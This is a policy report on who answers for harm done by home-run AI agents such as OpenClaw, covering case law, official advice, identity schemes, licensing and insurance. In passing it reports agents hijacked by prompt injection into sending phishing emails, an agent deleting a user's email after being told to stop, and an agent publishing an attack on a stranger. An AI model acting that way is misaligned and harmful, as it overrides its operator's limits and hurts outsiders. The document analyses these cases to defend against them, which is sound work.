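Spamhaus listed a marketing company, e360, as a spammer, and e360 sued. Spamhaus stopped defending the case, so the court entered a default judgment against it and awarded e360 $11.7 million. The court reduced this to $27,002 after a later hearing, and the appeals court reduced it to $3 (Hamilton, 2011, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*). The reductions were due more to e360's poor evidence of its losses than to whether Spamhaus had been right to list it.

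### Open Wi-Fi in the United States

Copyright owners who trace illegal file-sharing to a home connection often can't tell who was using it. Some have therefore argued that the subscriber was negligent in letting someone else use the connection.

In 2012, two federal courts rejected negligence claims against people whose internet connections others had allegedly used to infringe copyright. In *Liberty Media v. Tabora*, a New York judge held that federal copyright law displaced the claim against a man whose flatmate had allegedly downloaded a film. In *AF Holdings v. Doe*, a California judge reached the same conclusion about a man who had allegedly left his Wi-Fi unsecured, and added that he had no duty to protect the plaintiff's copyright.

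The Ninth Circuit went further in *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018). A film company had traced downloads to the internet connection of Thomas Gonzales, who ran an adult foster care home where residents and visitors could use it. The court held that being the subscriber wasn't enough to make him a plausible infringer, and that failing to stop someone else's infringement didn't make him liable for it, since nothing suggested he had encouraged it. The judges worried that a duty to monitor the connection would expose anyone who shares it with a relative, or who lacks the skill to keep a neighbour out, to liability. The film company had to pay about $17,000 of his legal fees.

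These rulings help Dana only a little. Copyright law doesn't displace a claim about phishing, and *Cobbler Nevada* was about copyright infringement, not negligence. The finding in *AF Holdings* that the subscriber had no duty helps her more, but he had only failed to stop someone from using his connection, while Dana ran the program that sent the emails.

### Germany, the EU and France

In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the case of a man who was on holiday when somebody used his Wi-Fi to share a song. He had never changed the router's factory password. The court refused to award damages, because he had neither shared the song nor knowingly helped. But it held that he was a *Störer*, someone who contributes to an infringement by neglecting a reasonable precaution, so the copyright owner could get an injunction and recover the cost of a lawyer's warning letter. The court required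 private users to have the protection that was customary when they bought the router and to set a sufficiently long password of their own, but not to keep paying for newer technology. In 2016 the court accepted a factory password as long as it was unique to the router and had no known weakness.

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of Tobias McFadden, who sold lighting and sound equipment near Munich and offered free Wi-Fi without a password. The court held that such a business doesn't owe damages for what its users do. A national court could still order it to set a password and to require users to identify themselves before getting it. The ruling relied on a protection for commercial services, so it doesn't necessarily cover a private household.

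Germany changed its law in October 2017, largely because fear of warning letters had discouraged cafés and others from offering public Wi-Fi. Copyright owners can no longer get damages or an ordinary injunction against someone merely for providing the connection, but they can ask for specific content to be blocked. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice said that blocking measures could include requiring a password in some cases.

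In 2010 a French decree made it an offence in itself, called *négligence caractérisée* (gross negligence), for a subscriber to fail, without a legitimate reason, to secure their internet connection or to do so diligently. Prosecutors could act only if Hadopi, a public agency, had already warned the subscriber by registered letter and someone used the connection to infringe copyright again within a year. The maximum fine was €1,500. A judge could also cut off the subscriber's internet access for up to a month, until the government abolished this penalty in 2013. In 2012 a court fined the first person convicted €150, although he said his wife had downloaded the songs.

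| Regime | What it asked of the individual | Who enforced it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open relays | Refuse strangers' outgoing mail | Blocklist operators and internet providers | Innocent people's mail blocked |
| US Wi-Fi rulings | No general duty to secure or monitor the connection | Nobody | Copyright owners bear losses when they can't find the infringer |
| Germany, 2010 ruling | Customary protection and a good password | Copyright owners, through the courts | Legal fees and less public Wi-Fi |
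| EU, *McFadden* | For a business, a password and identified users if a court orders it | Copyright owners, through the courts | Less anonymous internet access |
| France | Secure the connection, with penalties only after warnings | A public agency and prosecutors | Public money |

The news site Next INpact calculated in 2020 that the French agency Hadopi had cost about €82 million over a decade, while courts had imposed about €87,000 in fines. Fines are a poor measure of its success, since the agency also sent millions of warnings that may have changed people's behaviour. Even so, a similar agency for home agents would be hard to justify while nobody knows how often such agents cause harm.

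### A setting and a tendency

An exposed control panel closely resembles an open relay. Strangers either can or can't use it without a password, an outsider can usually check with a single request, and the operator can close it in a few minutes. The measures that worked on relays should therefore work here. A framework's author could make the program keep the panel offline until a password is set, and internet providers could add permission to scan for open panels to their customers' contracts, as RIPE proposed for relays. The German rule would be too lenient in one respect, because protection that was customary when Dana installed her agent may be useless six months later. Updates to OpenClaw are free, so the court's reason for sparing router owners doesn't apply to her.

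Weakness to prompt injection is a matter of degree. Suppose a tester runs ten independent attacks on each agent and blocklists any agent that fails even one. At the rates Dziemian and colleagues measured, the most resistant agent, which fails 0.5% of attacks, would have a 5% chance of being listed, while the least resistant, which fails 8.5%, would have a 41% chance of passing.

With 200 attacks the difference is obvious, because the first agent would fail about once and the second about 17 times. But even the best agents would then usually fail at least once, so somebody would have to decide what failure rate is acceptable. The tests would also be much more intrusive than Brown's. Each would be an attempt to hijack a stranger's agent, the operator would have to pay for the model's work, and a successful test might make the agent do real damage. The result would be out of date as soon as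 the operator changed models. It makes more sense to test models and frameworks in a laboratory, though a platform can't easily tell which ones an operator is using.

Even laboratory tests could miss faults that arise when an operator combines parts that work properly on their own. When open relays reappeared in 2012 and 2013, Spamhaus traced most of them to security devices that organisations had put in front of properly configured mail servers. The server accepted all mail from the device, and the device forwarded mail from strangers. Many owners found out only after a spammer had used the relay, and then struggled to understand what was wrong. A hobbyist who connects an agent to an email account, a browser and a dozen skills has many more combinations to get wrong.

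Exclusion would also be hard to limit to Dana's agent. If other administrators blocked her home IP address, they would also block everyone else in the household, and if they blocked her email provider's servers, they would block thousands of its other customers. Signed identities for agents might let administrators block only hers.

Warning people before penalizing them, as MAPS and the French agency did, would be fairer to hobbyists, who may not know that anything is wrong. Warnings suit harm that builds up slowly, such as repeated file-sharing. But Dana's agent did all its damage in one night, so a warning the next morning would have come too late.

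## What a careful operator does

Dana could have protected the twelve and the clinic only by taking precautions beforehand. Official bodies published plenty of advice on such precautions in 2026, mostly for organisations with security staff. A hobbyist needs a shorter list and some idea of which items matter for their agent.

### What officials advise

The day after the ABC reported on the gym, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) told individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority, and review, approve and monitor what they do, "particularly where interactions with third-party services or other users may occur". The advice about other users would have warned Bird, because a waitlist is made up of them, even though most people would call booking a gym class low-risk.

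*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends "graduated autonomy", in which an agent starts with little freedom and gets more as people learn its limits. It also recommends that people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval, based on how much harm each action could do and how easily it could be reversed. Some of its other recommendations are far beyond what a household could do, such as making agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code.

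Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August, which is also meant for organisations. Forkast reports that in July the US Congressional Research Service found no federal guidance specifically on agentic AI. That finding isn't quite right, because two American agencies had co-written the document above, but that document doesn't address hobbyists either.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre addresses individuals who connect an assistant to their email, calendar or shopping accounts. IMDA, the Singaporean regulator, gives the most practical advice in its OpenClaw case study, telling individuals to keep OpenClaw away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data. IMDA concedes that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful, and wants people to accept the risk deliberately instead of through settings they overlooked.

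### Limiting what the agent can reach

IMDA advises running OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a cloud server, with its own accounts, so that a hijacker or a malicious skill won't find the operator's tax returns or saved passwords there. An old laptop will do, so the main drawbacks are an evening's work and some lost convenience, since an agent with its own email address can't tidy the operator's inbox. OpenClaw's *Security* page also recommends a separate browser profile, because an agent using the operator's everyday browser can act in every account logged in there. But these measures mainly protect the operator. MJ Rathbun, an agent whose operator claimed to have used a virtual machine and separate accounts, still attacked a stranger.

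Giving an agent only the access its task needs protects outsiders too. An agent that can't send email can't send phishing emails, even if it is hijacked or overreaches. IMDA suggests using several narrow agents instead of one "all-powerful" agent. OpenClaw describes a variant that guards against prompt injection, in which a "reader agent" without tools summarises outside material and passes only the summary to the agent that can act. A planted instruction might survive in the summary, but it would have to get past both models. Restricting access makes the set-up more complicated and the assistant less useful. It is also impossible to restrict access narrowly on some websites; a gym login, for example, normally lets the agent do everything a member can do.

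Vetting skills blocks another route to hijacking. IMDA recommends choosing skills with public source code and a known publisher, and avoiding any that request more permissions than their stated purpose requires. Someone who can't read code has to rely on the publisher's reputation, and it is safest to install few skills.

Installing updates promptly closes published flaws, though it takes a few minutes and occasionally breaks a feature. OpenClaw also has a built-in security audit command that checks for mistakes such as an exposed control panel or settings that let strangers message the agent. Running it after every settings change is an easy way to catch careless set-up, but it can't stop the agent from obeying instructions on a web page.

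### Whether people read what they approve

Human approval can block both overreach and hijacking, but only if the agent has to wait for it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a researcher, apparently Summer Yue, whose agent began deleting her email even though she had told it to "confirm before acting", and continued when she told it to stop. IMDA advises enforcing approval through the system's controls because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction. OpenClaw can require approval before running commands, but does not by default.

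People also have to read the permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests its coding agent makes. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. A better test involved 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

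The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also using the study to justify replacing approval requests with that automated check. But even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

People seem to supervise agents better when they get fewer approval requests, written in plainer language. Yan studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of those seven. Among them, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% allowed a public post that the user was travelling, so some of the approvals may have reflected real preferences.

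Another group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending and deleting. They blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, while people who approved every action individually blocked 60%. The rule writers had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they usually said yes when asked. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison wasn't fully random, but the result doesn't support the idea that writing your own rules makes you safer.

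Many people let their agents act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not its effect. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and found that how closely they checked an agent depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task.

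An operator should require human approval only for actions that affect other people or can't be undone, and should make sure each request states the consequence. Most people would stop at "Cancel another member's place", but they might not stop at a line of code containing a booking number. If the framework offers an automated check, it can handle the other actions.

### Limits, logs and a way to stop

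Spending and sending limits work even when nobody is watching the agent. The Isle of Man centre recommends caps on spending, on retries and on how often an agent uses its tools. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* suggests that a shopper and an online retailer could agree on a spending limit for the shopper's agent. A prepaid card or a daily quota at the email provider sets a limit without the retailer's help, costs very little, and stays in force whatever the agent has read. Limits are most useful against hijackings and malfunctions that do harm through volume, but they don't prevent a single bad action.

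Logs let an operator find out what happened and prove it, though they don't prevent harm. OpenClaw's ordinary log may vanish when the computer restarts, but the program also saves a transcript of each session in the operator's files, so Dana may have more evidence than she expects. The transcripts can contain private messages and passwords, and OpenClaw suggests deleting old, unneeded ones. Keeping a few months of transcripts where the agent can't alter them seems a reasonable compromise.

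A stop switch limits the damage from any route, provided it works without the agent's cooperation. Ending the framework's process or cancelling the API key is enough, but sending the agent a message is not, as Yue's case shows. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, Britain's NCSC also wants organisations to be able to cut an agent off from the network and its model. A switch is free, but an operator can't use it while asleep, so an agent that runs overnight also needs an automatic cut-off, perhaps after its fiftieth email.

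The official advice barely covers complaints from outsiders. An agent that posts or sends messages should give an address where people can reach its operator. This wouldn't prevent the first harm, but it could help the operator stop it sooner. The operator would get some spam and perhaps lose some privacy, though the address needn't reveal a name. The agent shouldn't read that mailbox, because anyone could then plant instructions for it in a complaint.

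### The three cases again

In the gym case, a separate machine, a spending limit and a log would not have prevented the harm, which came from one request made with a login that the task required. Requiring Bird's approval for any change on someone else's website might have saved the stranger's place. The agent would have been interrupted when it first went past the booking limit, and again before the cancellation. If Bird had approved a clear request to cancel, the stranger would still have lost the place, but the decision would clearly have been Bird's.

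Dana could also have limited the agent to 100 emails, which would have prevented nearly all of the fraud. If she had also required her approval for email to strangers, none would have gone out overnight. The clinic might still have lost its $8,000, since a few probes could be enough to make its staff bring in help. To prevent the probes, Dana could have denied the agent use of the command line, as OpenClaw's strictest suggested settings do, or restricted which internet addresses it could contact. The second option would severely limit an agent whose job includes browsing the web.

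An operator who had read MJ Rathbun's posts before publication would have stopped the article, unless they wanted it published. The agent would still have argued with Shambaugh on GitHub if its comments there didn't need approval. If the operator had given a contact address, Shambaugh could have asked them directly to take the article down.

### More access, more care

Proportionality means that the operator's duty grows with the agent's access, its reach beyond the operator, and the difficulty of undoing its mistakes. Access and reversibility come from the official guidance. Reach matters separately because it distinguishes the risks operators take themselves from those they impose on others. An agent that can delete the only copies of its operator's family photographs has dangerous access, but the loss falls on the household, whereas an agent that can only post to a blog can harm strangers.

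| Tier | Example | What a careful operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports | Summarises news and a calendar; can't send, buy or delete | Installs updates, keeps the control panel closed, uses few and trusted skills |
| Acts with approval | Drafts emails and books classes, but waits before sending, paying or changing a booking | Also gives it separate accounts, sets limits, keeps logs and has a stop switch |
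| Acts unattended | Runs overnight with a payment card, an email account or a blog | Also uses a separate machine, low limits, an automatic cut-off and a contact address; holds posts and irreversible actions affecting others until someone has read them |

The tier depends on what the agent can do rather than what the operator intends. Bird's agent belonged in the highest tier because it could change live bookings without asking, even though he wanted a booking assistant, which sounds like the middle tier. Even the lowest tier carries some risk to outsiders. An agent that reads email and opens web pages can leak a friend's message by putting the text into a web address it visits.

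ASD and IMDA would probably tell hobbyists to avoid the highest tier. That advice is sound for an agent with a bank login but seems too strict for one that can spend only $20 from a prepaid card. None of this is law, but a court could treat the official advice as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

### Safe settings from the start

Framework developers could make much of this advice unnecessary by choosing safer default settings, which protect every new user, including those who never read the manual. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, for example, the program now accepts connections only from the same machine by default, and it can't be opened to other machines unless the operator has set up authentication. A new user is therefore unlikely to expose the control panel without a password by accident.

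Other defaults are looser. OpenClaw's sandbox is off until the operator turns it on. Its developers also don't act on reports of prompt injection unless it breaks through another protection. That leaves the operator to limit what a hijacked agent can do, and an inexperienced operator may not know to do so.

People also override safe defaults that get in their way. When Claude Code still asked for approval by default, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because the user has to configure each new capability.

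Safer defaults should come first wherever one setting suits nearly everyone, such as a closed control panel, a log that survives a restart or a cap on outgoing email. They would also make blame easier to assign, since an operator who has turned off a protection can hardly claim not to have known about it. But they can't replace the operator's judgement about whether an agent needs a bank login, or the five minutes it takes to read a blog post.

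### After something goes wrong

The operator should stop the agent at once without restarting the computer, because a restart could erase the log. OpenClaw's instructions are to end the program, close any outside access and replace the passwords and keys that may have leaked. The operator should copy the logs and transcripts before changing anything else. After that, IMDA recommends restoring the whole system from a clean copy, because a planted instruction can remain in the agent's memory after a restart.

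OpenClaw's instructions end with collecting material for a report and include nothing about the people the agent may have harmed. Dana should warn the recipients, from an account the hijacker can't use, and tell her email provider. A recipient who learns early that a message was fraudulent may still be able to stop a payment. The clinic would probably spend less than $8,000 if she sent its staff the log on the first morning.

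Admitting what happened may help someone sue the operator, so it is reasonable to get legal advice before discussing fault, but the warning shouldn't wait for that advice. If Dana knows about the emails and says nothing, she will find it harder to blame the hijacker for losses that a prompt warning would have prevented.

The agent that caused the harm shouldn't be the one to repair it. Bird's agent couldn't put the stranger back on the waitlist, but the gym's staff probably could have if he had called them. MJ Rathbun's operator could have deleted the article and posted a correction at the same address, where people following old links would see it.

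## Registration, licensing and insurance

Advice protects strangers only if operators follow it. Someone who has never read any can still run an agent, and the people it harms may be unable to find the operator, or may find that the operator has no money to compensate them. Governments have faced the same problems with cars, aircraft and radios, and have used four policy tools to deal with them.

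Identifying an agent means giving it a mark that outsiders can check, like a car's number plate. Registration records which person runs the agent with that mark. A licence is permission given to people who show competence, usually by passing a test. Compulsory insurance requires operators to arrange in advance for an insurer to pay for the harm they cause.

People could identify the agent MJ Rathbun by its name and GitHub account, but Shambaugh still couldn't find its operator. Registration is meant to solve that problem. Licensing is meant for operators who install an agent in one evening and leave the control panel open. Insurance is meant for someone like Dana, if a court ordered her to pay $68,000 and she had $5,000 in savings. None of these measures would have done much in the gym case, because Bird was easy to find, would have passed any reasonable test, and caused a loss that couldn't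 be valued in money.

### Three hobbies with rules

Hobbyists already follow rules of this kind when their equipment can affect strangers.

| | Amateur radio, United States | Recreational drones, United States | Bots on the English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Anyone transmitting on the amateur bands | Anyone flying a drone over 250 grams | Anyone whose bot edits beyond their own pages |
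| Test | 35 questions, 26 correct, for the entry licence | A free online test that lets people correct their mistakes | A supervised trial of the bot |
| Fee | $35 for ten years, plus a small exam charge | $5 for three years | None |
| Public mark | A call sign | A number on the drone and a radio broadcast | A separate account labelled as a bot |
| Who can find the operator | Anyone | The aviation authority and the police | Anyone can find the operator's account, but not necessarily a name |

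The rules for amateur radio come closest to dealing with unattended agents. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lets only certain kinds of station, such as repeaters and beacons, transmit with nobody at the controls. A remotely controlled station must stop transmitting within three minutes if the control link fails. The station's owner remains responsible throughout.

The FCC also has a rule about passing on other people's messages. An amateur whose station automatically forwards an unlawful message by accident isn't accountable for it, but has to stop once they know. The first station in a forwarding chain is treated more strictly, because its operator must either check who sent the message or accept responsibility for it. By analogy, Dana would answer for the phishing emails, since her agent took instructions from a web page without checking who wrote them. (She would have a fair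 reply, which is that a radio operator can check a sender and nobody can yet make a model reliably ignore one.)

Radio licensing works largely because transmissions can be traced. Other amateurs who are annoyed by interference can find the transmitter with a directional antenna. A licence doesn't prevent deliberate misuse. In 2022 the FCC proposed a $34,000 fine for a licensed amateur who transmitted on a channel that firefighters in Idaho were using.

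The US Remote ID system requires most drones that need registration to broadcast an identifier, their own position and the position of the controller or take-off point. A passer-by with a phone can pick up the identifier, but only the authorities can match it to a name. In Britain, the person responsible for a drone must register as its operator, and anyone who flies it must separately pass a 40-question test with a pass mark of 30.

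Good compliance figures for drones are scarce because registration counts leave out the people who didn't register. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that many local police forces knew little about Remote ID. A drone's broadcast helps a victim little if nobody with access to the register receives it. The system is still practical because a few manufacturers build most drones and can install the transmitter at the factory, and because anyone can check a drone's weight.

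Wikipedia regulates what bots may do on its own site. A bot's operator describes a specific task to a group of experienced volunteers, who usually allow a short trial, review the edits and approve or refuse the task. A bot approved to repair links can't rewrite biographies without another request. The operator is responsible for the bot's edits, and any administrator can block it within seconds.

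Anyone can copy OpenClaw in a minute and delete any code that identifies it, so a rule against possessing an unregistered agent would be almost impossible to enforce without searching people's computers. Wikipedia can enforce registration for bots because it controls the only site where they can make their edits. An email provider could similarly refuse to let unregistered agents send more than 100 messages a day. But a platform's rule applies only on that platform. Matplotlib's volunteers, for example, had no control over the blog where MJ Rathbun published its attack.

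### Giving an agent an identity

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which roughly means one user's session with it. The ID would contain a unique identifier and could also carry information such as safety certificates or a record of earlier incidents. In one example, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. The forums report the ID to the company running the agent, which investigates and shuts the agent down.

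People who run their own agents have no company to handle IDs for them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't determined how IDs would work for these people, who might be locked out of services that require one. They suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that automated the issuing of certificates websites use for secure connections. A framework such as OpenClaw could then request an ID during installation.

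An agent's ID doesn't have to name anyone. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that link an action to an agent and its user, and others that show only that some agent was involved. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favors identifiers that software generates cryptographically, which are unique worldwide without a central provider. This is convenient for hobbyists, but uniqueness alone doesn't make anyone accountable, since one person could generate a thousand identifiers.

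Connecting the identifier to a legal person is a separate step, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls identity binding and compares to the link between a licence plate and a driver. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when someone needed it, for example to bring a legal claim. Shambaugh could then have asked the intermediary for the operator's name instead of appealing on his blog for the operator to come forward. He might still have needed a court order, and the strength of his claim would still have mattered.

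The most advanced technical standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), deliberately leaves this step out. It is a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for the internet. An agent signs its requests with a secret key and publishes the matching public key at a web address, where websites can use it to check the signature. A website can then recognise the agent on its next visit, even from a different internet address, and block only that agent.

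According to the draft, a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one web address and set up another, and the protocol isn't designed to prevent this. Meunier and Major also warn against keys tied to a particular person, because websites could use them for tracking. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), lets agents publish a card stating their identity, purpose and expected request rate. The card would be a natural place for a careful operator to put a contact address.

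Neither a signature nor an ID reveals a hijacking. Dana's agent would have signed the hijacker's requests with her key, and the clinic would have seen a valid identity. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that overreliance on IDs could lead to false accusations against people without the expertise to defend themselves, and think investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive. An ID could lead the clinic to Dana, but the clinic would need her logs to find out what had happened.

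US government work has so far concentrated on companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that would link agents to their users and record what the agents do. The first phase covers businesses, which have more control over their systems. Agents that individuals run might come later. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

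### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a federal register that platforms could use to identify which agents to trust. The Act is mainly meant to promote competition, and it would require large platforms to give customers' agents access on the same terms as the customers themselves.

Whether a self-hosted agent needs to be registered depends on the definition of "provider". The June 2026 discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* expressly includes "a user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf". A custodial user agent is one that a user has authorised to deal with a large platform. Unless the version introduced on 21 July drops that clause, Dana would be a provider and would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before her agent used the new interfaces. Davis Wright Tremaine, however, reads the bill as assuming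 that consumers will get their agents from other companies.

Registering might not be hard, because the draft allows the FTC to accept self-attestation, in which providers declare that they meet the requirements. The FTC or an independent certification body would then evaluate the registration within 180 days. The FTC could recognise such bodies if they publish standards and reassess agents periodically, and if no single agent provider or large platform supplies most of their revenue. A certified agent would be presumed to comply unless evidence showed otherwise. The FTC could remove a provider whose agent broke the rules. None of this requires Dana to pass an exam or buy insurance, so the scheme is closer to registration with optional certification than to a licence.

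The bill would do little for the people Dana's agent harmed. Only platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to open an interface, which leaves out the clinic and almost any gym. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, and OpenClaw often works that way. Dana's agent could keep using the ordinary website, and the platform might not notice.

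The duties in the draft also mostly protect the agent's user, not outsiders. An agent must not harm its user, must follow the user's directions and must keep records for the user. These protections are valuable when a company supplies the agent, but when Dana is both operator and user, she owes most of these duties to herself. The draft does require an agent to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, but it leaves enforcement to the FTC. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office, the FTC and other agencies would develop proposals for preventing harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake", so measures to address harm to outsiders would come later.

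Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the technology needed to implement Warner's draft exists. Nobody can yet reliably record why an agent did something, and the draft calls for better security than is currently possible. Goodman also thinks that registration may depend on the FTC being more independent than it is, since the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. The FTC's independence matters more for a register of people who publish through agents than for a register of shopping apps, because the agency could silence a critic by removing them from the register.

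### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act does not apply its rules for deployers to most hobbyists. It defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except where the use is part of "a personal non-professional activity". A separate article exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when their activity is "purely" personal and non-professional. Dana therefore has none of the deployer duties a company would have for the same agent, such as supervising certain high-risk systems.

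The exception covers deployers, but the definition of "provider" contains nothing similar. An individual who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name can be a provider, and the Act counts supply for one's own use as putting it into service. On a literal reading, a hobbyist who builds an agent from parts might therefore be its provider. The practical effect would usually be small, because the heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems.

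The word "purely" in the AI Act's exemption for personal activity may cause more trouble. The EU's data protection law has a similar exemption for household activities, and in 2003 the Court of Justice refused to apply an earlier version of it to a Swedish woman who had put information about fellow churchgoers on a public website. If the court read the AI Act the same way, an agent with a public blog might fall outside the exemption even if its operator earned nothing. But the AI Act contrasts personal activity with professional activity, not public activity, so the better reading is probably that an unpaid blog is exempt.

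China's main rules on generative AI, which took effect in 2023, apply to people and companies that offer generative AI services to the public. Providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms if their service can influence public opinion. Someone who runs an agent only for personal use isn't offering a service, so these rules don't require a licence. Since September 2025, however, private users who post AI-generated material on Chinese platforms have had to declare it and use the platform's label.

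China also has less need for a separate register, because it requires internet users to give their real identity when they get a connection or open many kinds of account. The authorities there could trace MJ Rathbun's operator much more easily, but they can also use the same system to trace dissidents.

### What a home policy covers

A typical American homeowner's policy includes liability coverage, often up to $100,000. It pays when the policyholder accidentally injures someone or damages their tangible property, and it usually pays for a lawyer to defend against such a claim. Policies seldom mention AI agents, so coverage depends mainly on the kind of loss.

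If an agent turned off the heating and the pipes flooded the flat below, the insurer would probably have to pay. Dana's policy would probably not help her, because the losses in her case were purely financial. A claim over the article about Shambaugh would require an optional extension that includes defamation, which insurers confusingly call "personal injury" cover. Home policies also commonly exclude business activities, so an operator who starts selling an agent's services may lose whatever cover they had.

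The policies therefore exclude much the same losses as negligence law does. Dana doesn't need insurance for purely economic losses while she isn't liable for them. But if a legislature made her liable, her existing policy wouldn't automatically cover them.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their cover, mostly in business insurance. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for cover such as directors' and professional liability. Home policies use different forms, so these exclusions don't directly affect a hobbyist, but home insurers could adopt similar ones if claims appeared.

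Li explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article about commercial insurance, that the risk from agents is hard to price because they leave a thin audit trail and may behave differently each time. The risk is also hard to price when individuals run agents at home, where the records are usually worse.

### Making operators buy insurance

Some countries require hobbyists to carry insurance. Germany, for example, requires drone owners to have liability insurance, even for small drones flown for fun. A similar rule for agents would address a weakness of strict liability, which gives operators little incentive to prevent harm if they can't pay damages.

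In the earlier example, an approval step costs $600 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $50,000 loss from 3% to 1%. An insurer that could see which operators required approval could charge them $1,000 less. Even an operator with no savings would then be $400 a year better off requiring approval.

If the insurer can't see this, it has to charge both operators the same. The precaution then costs $600 and saves nothing on the premium, so insurance makes people less careful. Making the policyholder pay the first $5,000 of any loss helps only slightly, because approval reduces the chance of paying it by two percentage points, which is worth $100 a year. To reward the precaution with a lower premium, the insurer would need to inspect the agent's settings or logs, but the logs contain the operator's private messages. A framework that could certify a few settings without revealing anything else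 would make insurance much more practical.

*Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems*, a paper by Marcel Osmond for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), combines several of these ideas and uses OpenClaw as its example. Agents would be grouped into tiers by capability, with strict liability for the higher tiers. Operators and companies in those tiers would have to keep and audit logs of their agents' actions. The paper also proposes capital charges, modelled on the rules that make banks hold money against possible losses, and a safe harbour for deployers who adopt "constitutional AI governance".

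Tying strict liability to a tier is sensible because someone whose agent summarises the news shouldn't carry the same burden as someone whose agent has a payment card. But the danger from a home agent also depends on its permissions, which would make a better boundary. Capital charges suit hobbyists very badly. If people like Dana had to set aside $68,000, enough to cover one accident like hers, only the wealthy could run agents of that kind. Insurance serves the same purpose by letting people share the risk.

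A compensation fund would pay victims without anyone having to find the operator. D'Souza's *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI* describes a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that compares ordinary liability, immunity in return for precautions, and no-fault compensation. Britain already has something like no-fault compensation for road accidents. Motor insurers fund a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers.

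A levy on model subscriptions could finance a similar fund for agents. If one operator in 10,000 caused a $68,000 loss each year, the levy would be $6.80 a year per operator, which few people would notice. If one in 100 did, it would be $680. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and a legislature would have to find out before designing the fund. A flat levy would also give operators no reason to be careful, unless the fund could reclaim money from reckless ones. People who run models at home would pay nothing, although some of those models are the easiest to hijack.

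### The case against licensing

The simplest objection to a licence is that the people who most need one won't apply. If 90% of operators registered but the other 10% caused half of the harm, the register would help with only half of the incidents while burdening nine operators in ten. Defenders can answer that few people think driving licences are useless just because some drivers don't have one. But the police can stop a car and ask for a licence, whereas a website receives an agent's visit as a series of requests. Meunier and Major point out in their draft that an unsigned request is no evidence that the sender is evading anything.

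An exam would also be hard to write because agent software changes quickly. The physics in a radio exam stays true for the ten years of the licence, but the right answer to a question about OpenClaw's safest settings could change before the candidate got a result. An exam could still test lasting principles, such as never giving an agent more access than its task requires. The drone test suggests a simpler version, in which the framework asks five questions during installation and explains any wrong answers. Nobody would fail, but anyone who later claimed not to have known about the danger would be less convincing.

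Certifying the agent instead of the person also has problems. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Dubious sites had more to gain from the badge. Chan, Wei and colleagues also note that certifying companies would achieve little if many users modify and run their own agents. If Dana installed another skill, her agent could immediately lose the property its certificate described.

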